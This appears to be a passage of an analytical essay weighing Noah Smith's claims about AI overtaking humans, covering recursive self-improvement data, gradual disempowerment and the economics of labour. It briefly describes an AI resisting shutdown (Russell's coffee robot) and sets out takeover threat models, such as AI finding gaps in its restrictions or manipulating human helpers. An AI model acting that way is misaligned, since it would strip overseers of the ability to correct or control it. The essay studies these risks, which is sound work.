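Smith named two weaknesses that he said engineers would "eventually" fix: AI's lack of long-term memory and its inability to learn as it works. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks neither is fixed yet. He expects superintelligence by 2030, so he has no reason to exaggerate what is missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work misunderstand what automating a job involves.

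A company trains a model and gives everyone the same finished copy. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in that conversation, or in notes that the model can read later, but the model doesn't change. Notes help a lot, but Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart in Epoch's test suggests that they aren't the same as practice.

These gaps affect whether AI can improve itself. Learning on the job is a research problem, so AI that was good at research might solve it. But a researcher who can't develop a sense of what works is less likely to solve hard problems. Smith gave no date for a fix, so the lack of one after ten months doesn't refute him, but it does count against his "couple of years" if people's remaining lead depends on these two abilities.

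### How the loop could speed up or fade

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. If each improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI's ability. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so whether there is an explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than this difficulty slows it down.

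Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its ability takes one year. The improved AI then gets through research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs three times as much research, it takes 3/2 = 1.5 years. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 years. Continuing in the same way gives:

| | Each doubling is 3 times as hard as the last | Each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last |
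|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 1.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Third doubling | 2.25 years | 0.56 years |
| Fourth doubling | 3.38 years | 0.42 years |
| Total for four | 8.13 years | 2.73 years |

If each doubling is $k$ times as hard as the one before, doubling number $n$ takes $(k/2)^{n-1}$ years. When $k$ is less than 2, the times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds $1/(1-k/2)$, which is 4 years when $k$ is 1.5. Taken literally, the example implies that AI's ability would become infinite after four years. In reality, something the example leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, would slow it down first. But ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take less than 3.8 years.

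Research gets harder in both columns, so evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find can't rule out an explosion by itself. The evidence would also have to show that the difficulty grows faster than the research effort.

One optimistic assumption in the example is that AI does the research without people. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly but people still did the remaining fifth at their usual speed, research would go at most five times as fast, however capable the AI became.

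### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, gives the most detailed figures on how much research AI can do by itself. In October, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

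Doubling in seven months is fast, and a company that lets its researchers use that much AI presumably thinks it is worthwhile. But a 46% success rate doesn't make research nearly twice as fast, because someone has to choose the tasks and work out which ones failed. The figure also covers only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not all of OpenAI's research.

Google DeepMind looked at its overall rate of progress instead, and in October it reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) says that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

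In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is rather different from the October report, but Google released stronger models between the two statements, so both could be true. He may also have been using the term loosely, to mean that AI helps the people who build it. An executive's explanation of recent success is weaker evidence than the report's measurements.

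Arvind Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to infer an explosion from automation figures. He was responding to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, and he listed several things that people conflate: delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process, and making faster progress. As a precedent, he cites software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they release new versions only moderately faster and that the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to end up doing the work that falls between tasks and is too vague to specify as one, and to keep limiting the overall speed.

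### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence against Narayanan's view comes from a study that measured the rate of progress. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they found AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

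METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

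The estimate depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and on many of the benchmarks they are close to the maximum. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is simpler and more definite than what METR measured.

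METR's guess about the cause is much harder to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment and said openly what kind of material was missing, so there is no particular reason to distrust it, but the 80% is an expert guess that nobody outside can reproduce.

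METR also had access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. He says the unreleased models rule this out. That would help to explain why outsiders had seen so little acceleration, but it can't explain Google DeepMind's result, because Google was measuring its own models.

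In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, works out what a doubling would require. Cotra treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double that to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the usual rate.

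Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. In the simple model Cotra uses, if labor and computers for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling that rate with the same computers then takes four to nine times the labor. Since the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, she thinks researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast today.

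Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In July, METR (2026) listed two earlier self-reported estimates, of about four times and about two times, and noted that both sources advise great caution. Anthropic had also reported an eightfold increase in the amount of code that its engineers add to its systems. In a comment on an analysis of this figure by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half goes to work that every result also needs. Even if coding took no time, the number of results could then only double. If the amount of code rises eightfold, either much of the extra code is worth less, or people are using code to replace other kinds of work.

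### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who foresaw how cheap solar power would become, argued against an intelligence explosion in a guest post on Smith's blog on 27 September. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts the real world well inside the slow column of the table above. He argues that AI automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. According to a later post, large groups of agents are also less effective than many people believe.

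Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, makes this the weakest part of his case, though his other arguments don't depend on it. He had acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Even if METR is right, one acceleration doesn't have to lead to another. Growth in the top score on Epoch's index had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, when, as Epoch AI notes, companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. After that, the score rose in a straight line. The acceleration at Anthropic could be a similar one-time speedup, caused by the arrival of useful research agents and followed by steady progress. This is possible because, by Cotra's arithmetic, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. METR would have to find a second acceleration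 to tell an explosion from a one-time speedup.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, for the reason given earlier. Their finding on cost is more useful, because a self-improvement loop that needs more and more outside money is not yet sustaining itself.

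### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel's main argument for the other side is that AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium problem in 2026, and that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is now good at. In both, he says, progress often comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas across neighboring fields, and AI can check its answers and practice thousands of times. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people.

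The comparison works for part of AI research. An agent that tries to make a program run faster, or a small model learn better, gets a clear score and can try again at once. The comparison is less convincing for the largest models. A computer can check a proof step by step, but a company has to train a frontier model to find out whether a new training method works in one, and a method that helped a small model may do nothing for a large one. METR noted in July that agents might do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies already use.

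Mathematics also had a stock of open problems that nobody had tried very hard to solve, and AI went through many of them at once. Patel expects the same in AI research, where he sees "a ton of low-hanging fruit". If he is right, there could be a burst of progress followed by a return to harder problems. The burst would be very important while it lasted, even if it never became self-sustaining.

### Smith's essay of 20 November

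Smith returned to the question in his 20 November essay. It begins with his favorite science-fiction author, Vernor Vinge, in whose stories AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it crosses some threshold. Smith says nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether such an event is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He summarizes both sides without choosing between them, and says he has grown "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion to have.

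He had already given a reason in his introduction to Naam's post in September, where he called himself agnostic about an explosion. He wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike, whether or not it "explodes into an actual god in 2027".

The first table gives this some support. Even in the slow column, where the loop fades and each doubling takes longer than the last, AI's ability doubles five times in a little over 13 years. Starting from the end of 2026, that would make it 32 times greater by early 2040. The example doesn't show what 32 times the ability would mean in practice, but skepticism about an explosion is clearly compatible with a great deal of progress. Naam himself expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

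Smith's February thesis does not depend on an intelligence explosion. His first claim requires AI to keep improving until it passes people at what they still do better, which steady progress is enough to achieve. His second claim is reportedly about decades rather than months. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams observes that the usual predictions about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Smith's argument depends mostly on the first of these views.

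Two of Smith's claims in February do depend on AI improving AI quickly. One is his forecast that humans will lose their place within "the next couple of years", which slow improvement could easily delay. The other is that humans may not be in the loop of AI development "for very much longer". In late 2026, Google's engineers were still involved in 88% of its code changes, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning.

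A plateau would damage Smith's first claim most if AI stopped improving while people still had better judgment or learned better from experience. Diminishing returns could cause one if they became severe enough, or if the money ran out first. The measurements from 2026 don't look like a plateau, since Google's index was still rising and Anthropic's was rising faster than before. But these indexes mostly measure well-specified tasks, and people still lead largely in work that nobody has managed to specify.

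## Whether being smarter brings control

Even if Smith is right that AI will soon outdo people at every mental task that matters, his second claim, that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands, also depends on the more intelligent side ending up in control. He supports this premise mainly by pointing to people's control of animals and Europeans' takeover of North America. In both cases the winners had more than intelligence, including bodies, weapons and purposes of their own, and AI doesn't yet have all of these.

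### Tigers and gorillas

The tiger in Smith's essay is an odd choice for an argument about intelligence, since tigers are dangerous because they are strong. More tigers live in captivity than in the wild. This partly supports Smith's premise, because intelligence let people dominate animals that could easily kill a person. But it also shows that a dangerous creature may control nothing, since a zookeeper can work near tigers for years as long as the enclosure holds.

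Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a better comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He calls it the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

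Unlike Smith, Russell doesn't think the answer is settled, because people get to design AI, whereas gorillas didn't design humans. He thinks the danger comes from giving a machine a fixed objective. For example, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell would build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. Nobody knows whether this will work for very capable systems.

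The history of gorillas also complicates the link between intelligence and control. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and posed little threat to gorillas for nearly all of that time. The threat came with guns, roads, logging and a human population in the billions, although human brains had hardly changed. Smith could reply that intelligence made these developments possible and that AI will need far less time. That is reasonable, but it means that a smarter species gains control only after it has built up the means to do so.

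Each comparison makes assumptions about the stronger side that may not be true of AI:

| Stronger side | Its goals | Its autonomy | Its physical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger beside a person | Its own appetites | Complete | Its own body |
| Humans beside gorillas | Human wants, with little thought for gorillas | Complete | Tools, numbers and use of land |
| Settlers beside Native Americans | Land for themselves and their children | Their own governments and families | Weapons, ships and growing numbers |
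| AI beside people in 2026 | Whatever its training and its users' instructions gave it | Long stretches of work on computers that people own | Mostly the people and machines that carry out its output |

Smith himself has questioned the first column. In the interview with Shapira soon after the essay, he said he now realized that an AI could remain a "dutiful slave" to humans even as its power and autonomy increased massively. If so, AI could become far more capable than people without taking control from them. Its abilities would add to the power of whoever gave it orders. That might be bad for everyone else, but it isn't the future his essay describes.

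### How Europeans won

The settler comparison avoids some of these problems because Smith applies it to whole systems. But according to Huxiu, he also says that Native Americans lost control of their destiny on the day Europeans landed, and the history doesn't support that. The first Europeans known to have landed were the Norse, about a thousand years ago. Only the Norse had iron weapons, but according to the sagas, they gave up and left after fighting with the people they met.

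Even after Columbus, European control came slowly. In his 2022 book *Indigenous Continent*, the historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues that Native nations held most of North America well into the nineteenth century, even though European maps showed otherwise. Smith's imaginary Sioux of 1840 belonged to a rising power. The Point's *On Preservation* retells the story of Plenty Coups, a leader of the neighboring Crow, from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*. When Plenty Coups was a child, the Crow were fighting for survival against other tribes, and the Sioux were the enemy they feared most. The Crow had ways of thinking about defeat by the Sioux, but none that prepared them for what white Americans would do.

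Between 1840 and about 1880, the United States forced the Sioux onto reservations too. So Smith is right that a people can look secure shortly before it loses control. But we can say the outcome was certain from the first landing only because we know how it ended, and nobody knows yet how AI will turn out.

Historians also disagree about why Europeans won, though few would cite intelligence. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond traces Europe's advantages to geography and to the plants and animals available for farming. He rejects the idea that Europeans were more intelligent.

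Disease was a large part of why Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. A team led by the geographer Alexander Koch estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the population, some 55 million people, had died by 1600. Such figures are uncertain, but a comparison with Africa shows how much disease mattered. Alfred Crosby argued in *Ecological Imperialism* (1986) that Europeans replaced local populations in temperate lands where their germs, livestock and weeds did well. In tropical Africa they had the same writing, ships and metallurgy as in the Americas, but diseases hindered them, and they held little of the interior until late in the nineteenth century.

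They also had local help. Matthew Restall's 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* disputes the story that a handful of Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire. Hernán Cortés besieged its capital with roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Native allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, a rival state that had its own reasons to fight. Later, farther north, population mattered more. The 1840 census counted about 17 million people in the United States, while the Sioux numbered only in the tens of thousands.

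None of this proves that superior intelligence wouldn't bring control. Native Americans and Europeans were equally intelligent, so the conquest doesn't show what happens when one side is smarter. But it is evidence that a side can win by other means, some of which have counterparts in AI. Agents are easy to copy, which gives AI an advantage in numbers. Tlaxcala's counterpart would be a company or government that hands power to AI to beat a human rival.

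### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject Smith's premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people who worry about AI should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

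Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. AI's growing capability first brings it power, and then the powerful AI acts against people's interests. Many writers on superintelligence think nobody can prevent the first step, so they hope alignment will prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to stop those capabilities from turning into power.

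Suppose a brilliant AI manages a warehouse. It can use only the warehouse's own systems, can't spend more than $500 without approval, and shuts down if its orders become erratic. It may be far more intelligent than the owner, but it has very little power. Engineers already use restrictions like these. Giving a program only the access it needs is called least privilege, and a mechanism that halts a system when it passes a set limit is called a circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because either that person tends to start approving actions without scrutiny, or the company loses to a competitor that skips the approvals.

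The difficulty is that the owner might earn more with a limit of $50,000 than with a limit of $500. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to prevent most recklessness, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and fell behind.

That example is persuasive for products whose failures are public and hurt the company that sold them. It is less persuasive for AI that rarely fails, because supervision, like code review, can then cost more than it saves. Smith writes on Noahpinion that he expects "brute economic forces" to push people out of the loop wherever possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have some of the strongest reasons to give AI more freedom.

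Their optimism also depends on the assumption that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If it does become more capable, it may find gaps in its restrictions that nobody thought to close. But people would lose control only if AI also had a reason to look for the gaps and the means to use them, and Smith's premise includes neither.

### Smith's three missing conditions

In a March 2026 post that Asia Times republished, a few weeks after the tiger essay, Smith bets that AI could defeat humans and take control of the Earth right away if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the entire chain that produces AI. He concedes he might be wrong about this, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years.

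Smith compares control of AI's production chain to humans' control over their own reproduction. The chain runs from mining and refining through chip factories and data centers to robot manufacturing. An AI that controlled it could continue to exist without people. If an AI killed everyone today, it would soon stop working because nobody would repair the power stations. Smith thinks AI will need people to act for it in the physical world "for years to come".

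These conditions are hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity no longer controls its destiny. If AI needs all three to take over and doesn't have them, it can't yet take over. Smith also suggests that anyone who doesn't want to hand the planet to an "alien intelligence" should think about restricting at least one of the three, which makes sense only if people can still do so.

He doubts that they will. In a footnote he predicts that people will be using AI to make money from business software right up to the end. This pessimism about human cooperation may be correct, but it is different from saying that a smarter being has taken the decision away. People would lose control because they couldn't agree on a limit while they still had the power to impose one. An ordinary reader, who can't impose a limit alone, may see no practical difference, but the distinction matters a great deal to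 a government.

Of the three, the production chain looks easiest to restrict, because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, and governments already control where it may sell them. The other two look harder, because outsiders can't see how much freedom a company gives its agents, and robots have thousands of harmless uses. Smith thinks AI will probably become clever enough to get around physical safeguards anyway, so he sees restrictions mainly as a way to gain time.

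History also suggests that a conqueror doesn't have to be self-sufficient. Cortés's men ate food that local people grew, and Spain's rule in Mexico relied on Native labor for three centuries. Similarly, an AI that needed human technicians might still be able to direct them by paying them or exploiting their rivalries. Smith's conditions describe what AI would need to survive without people, but AI could take control before it met them.

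### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that even if no AI ever rebels, people could permanently lose their influence through a long series of steps that each seem sensible.

Their argument starts from the fact that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but these work better when the institution can't do without them. A government that ignores its citizens may face a general strike, or an army that refuses to fire. As AI takes over the work, that pressure disappears:

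- In the economy, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and people's share of income falls. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
- In government, the state gets its revenue from taxes on AI and uses AI for administration and policing. It becomes less dependent on its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already are.
- In culture, AI writes more of what people read and provides more of their company. Ideas spread because they hold attention or suit AI systems, whether or not they are good for people.

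Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies with more money can buy more political influence and get laws that favor further automation, while culture changes what voters find normal. People usually use one of these systems to correct another, for example by passing a law to restrain an industry, but that fails if all of them are drifting in the same direction.

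Suppose that a supermarket chain lets AI agents do its purchasing because they get lower prices. Its rivals do the same to stay competitive, and suppliers soon start writing their offers for agents to read. Fifteen years later, the government wants people to make purchasing decisions again. It finds that, although nobody forced any of these changes, the automated companies now pay most of its taxes, its own AI drafted the food regulations, and nobody under forty has ever bought food wholesale.

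The purchasing managers were acting in their own interests, so this route doesn't require the superhuman persuasion that some people fear. It could work even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

The adoption of horses on the Great Plains may be a better guide to this process than the arrival of Europeans. In *On Historical Thinking; Thinking about Technology*, the historian Sowards describes how peoples there adopted horses and turned to hunting bison. This gave them a chance of greater wealth, but they grew fewer crops, which weakened the position of women and made whole groups' food supply less secure. The networks that brought horses and guns also brought disease and settlers. Sowards warns that the past doesn't supply exact analogs. Still, people chose to adopt a useful technology,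 and it made them more dependent.

Smith also describes a danger of depending on AI. Farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. On Noahpinion he imagines that software failing when too few people remember how to program, causing famine within weeks. He takes the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. As evidence that skills are already eroding, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who wrote the code by hand.

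Smith doesn't rank this among his worst fears, because many companies make AI and people could ask one system to repair what another broke. That is a good answer to sabotage by a single AI, but it leaves people just as dependent on AI in general.

Replies to Kulveit and colleagues mostly concern alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could make each AI do what its user intends at little extra cost. He was more worried that a small group of people would use AI to seize power. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, in February 2025 considered gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if alignment is solved, because people who hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those who don't.

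They disagree mainly about whether loyal AI can solve a problem that everyone's choices create together. A perfectly loyal AI might correctly advise a purchasing manager that keeping human buyers would bankrupt her company. But loyal AIs might also help all the supermarkets and the government agree on a limit and enforce it, which people find difficult by themselves. Nobody yet knows whether AI will do more to help cooperation or competition. Because the process is slow, people have years to notice it and change course.

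### Jobs, energy and ownership

Smith's essay reportedly makes ownership the weak point, because both wages and welfare depend on people still owning things. This seems to contradict his best-known argument about AI. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, argues that most people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at all of them.

He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up the least to do it. His example is a doctor's appointment. The table uses his figures, except for the $50, which is invented to complete it:

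| | Value as a doctor | Value as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| A person, working for one hour | $200 | $50 |

AI is five times as good a doctor as the person. But a unit of compute used for an appointment produces $1,000 of medicine, when it could have produced $2,000 of engineering. If AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, compared with $1,050 if they swap jobs and $2,000 if AI does the engineering and the person does nothing. The person is therefore worth employing, and in a very rich society might be paid very well.

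The result depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as compute, which human brains don't use. Energy and land don't qualify because people need them too. Suppose the resources that support the doctor for an hour of work could produce extra compute instead. A tenth of a unit would be worth $200 in engineering, the same as the appointment. If the resources would yield only a twentieth of a unit, worth $100, the doctor can outbid the data center for them. If they would yield a fifth, worth $400, the data center outbids her, and she can't afford to eat even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

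Progress in AI can move that threshold. If AI's engineering became ten times as valuable while an appointment still brought in $200, the data center would get the appointment's resources whenever it could use them to produce more than a hundredth of a unit. If rich patients were willing to pay $2,000, the threshold would return to a tenth. So people's wages have to keep up with the value of compute, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they will. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects more broadly that the principle doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

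Smith acknowledges the problem and uses horses to explain it. Their food became cheaper, but they also needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and motor vehicles made both more valuable for other purposes. He offers two reasons why people might do better. Turning energy into compute is difficult because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so other bottlenecks may limit AI first. Governments would also probably step in before their citizens starved.

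Steve Newman, a blogger who writes about AI, challenged the first reason in an email exchange in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about wealth would keep feeding inefficient human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that this depended on the technology, but that a single rule limiting the energy that goes to data centers could protect human jobs. He also liked the idea of nationalizing natural resources and sharing the proceeds, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. They agreed that mass poverty should be quite avoidable.

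In a similar debate in the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader argued that it would make more sense to get rid of people and spend their resources on more AI. Another replied that this is true only if AI is a perfect substitute for people, and noted that top chess players still have jobs although computers play much better. Chess players have jobs because people enjoy watching them. Those spectators need money, which again raises the question of ownership.

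In his 2024 argument, Smith explicitly assumed that people own AI and receive the profits, and he listed the possibility that AI would "successfully demand ownership" as a worry. His change of mind in 2026 drops the assumption about ownership but leaves comparative advantage intact. His remedies have a similar weakness. A government can limit data centers or share out oil money only while it controls them, so these measures are ways to keep control and won't help people regain it.

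Native American history supports Smith's point that ownership can be worth little. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could sell their land only to the federal government. In 1887 Congress began to break up reservations into private plots and open much of the rest to settlers. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million by 1934. Most of that loss came through laws, sales and taxes, after the fighting had ended. A deed protects its owner only if the courts and police will enforce it. Even people who owned everything in the world would be safe only while they also controlled enforcement, so property alone can't keep them in control.

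### Sharing the planet

Two months before the tiger essay, Smith wrote that he wasn't very afraid of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. As he later summarized it on Noahpinion, his argument was that any AI capable of fully controlling the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. He notes that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and expects the same of smarter AI. He told Shapira that a superintelligence would have very little reason to kill people, and that there would be many godlike AIs rather than one.

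Shapira disagrees that an AI that nobody had made good would make itself good, or at least harmless. There is a strong reason to share his doubt, because an AI has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and one that cares nothing for people gains nothing by starting to care. It might see that cooperation serves its goals, but it would cooperate only as long as that was true. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, a series of debates recorded in June 2026, Shapira goes further, claiming that the equilibrium would be lethal even if people managed to align superintelligence.

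Smith's evidence comes from creatures that can feel sympathy for one another and usually have something to trade. His own settler analogy is a counterexample, because the United States was far richer than the nations whose land it took and grew richer while taking it.

The idea that there will be many AIs is more promising and has some historical support. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how Native peoples around the Great Lakes kept much of their independence for more than a century, partly because France and Britain both needed them as allies. Their position weakened when France withdrew in 1763 and collapsed after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped supporting them. Competing AIs could protect people in the same way, but only while the AIs kept competing and people had something to offer them.

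Shapira's case has a gap too. An AI that doesn't value people won't necessarily have a reason to kill them, and trying to could go badly for the AI if other powerful AIs objected. It might ignore people instead, but they could still die as a result, as ants can when builders clear a field.

Even if Smith is right about coexistence, he has answered only the fear of extinction. An AI could feed, protect and trade with people and still decide how much of the planet they may use. Mountain gorillas live under roughly this arrangement. Their population has grown to just over a thousand because human governments decided to protect them. A different decision could reverse that growth, and the gorillas would have no say in it.

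Some of the people who build AI appear to have accepted this future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence and hoped it would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that this view was not unusual there.

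People who survive under someone else's rule can also lose the things they wanted to do with their lives. The Crow avoided destruction, partly by siding with the United States against the Sioux. Before they lived on a reservation, Crow warriors earned honor by "counting coups", which meant tallying feats such as striking an armed enemy with a stick. There were no battles on the reservation, so even a brave young man could no longer earn that honor.

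## Who decides so far in the economy, laboratories and governments

In late 2026 people still made the decisions that Smith expects AI to take over. Investors chose how much to spend on data centers, companies chose which models to train and release, and judges ruled on disputes between those companies and the government. Smith's second claim is false if it describes the present, but it is much harder to dismiss as a forecast, because when outside reviewers agreed that one leading company's models posed little risk, their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough yet.

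### Jobs and productivity

If Kulveit and colleagues are right that employers and governments serve people partly because they need them, employment roughly measures how much leverage people have left. By that measure, they have lost little so far. Four days after the tiger essay, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that job creation had been near zero for a year. But the labor force had hardly grown either, and unemployment was close to what many economists consider its long-run level, so the lack of job creation doesn't suggest mass replacement by machines. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, call AI's effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed".

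If AI were replacing much human effort, productivity (the value of what people produce in an hour of work) should be rising unusually fast. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives average US productivity growth as 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026; roughly "Has AI really raised productivity?") reports that the economist Jason Furman puts the average since the end of 2019 at 2.1%. That adds up to about 14%, of which Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point. He expects AI to help raise growth to around 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

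| Productivity growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years for output per hour to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | US average since 2007 | 44 |
| 2.1% | US average since the end of 2019 | 33 |
| 2.3% | US average from 1947 to 2007 | 30 |
| 2.5% | Furman's forecast | 28 |
| 10% | Silicon Valley's hopes, as Furman describes them | 7 |

Some economists see a bigger effect. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson says productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov told 冯 that the growth of 2024 and 2025 was no AI miracle, and that it slowed in 2026. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They report that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, which is a good reason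 to doubt Brynjolfsson's explanation.

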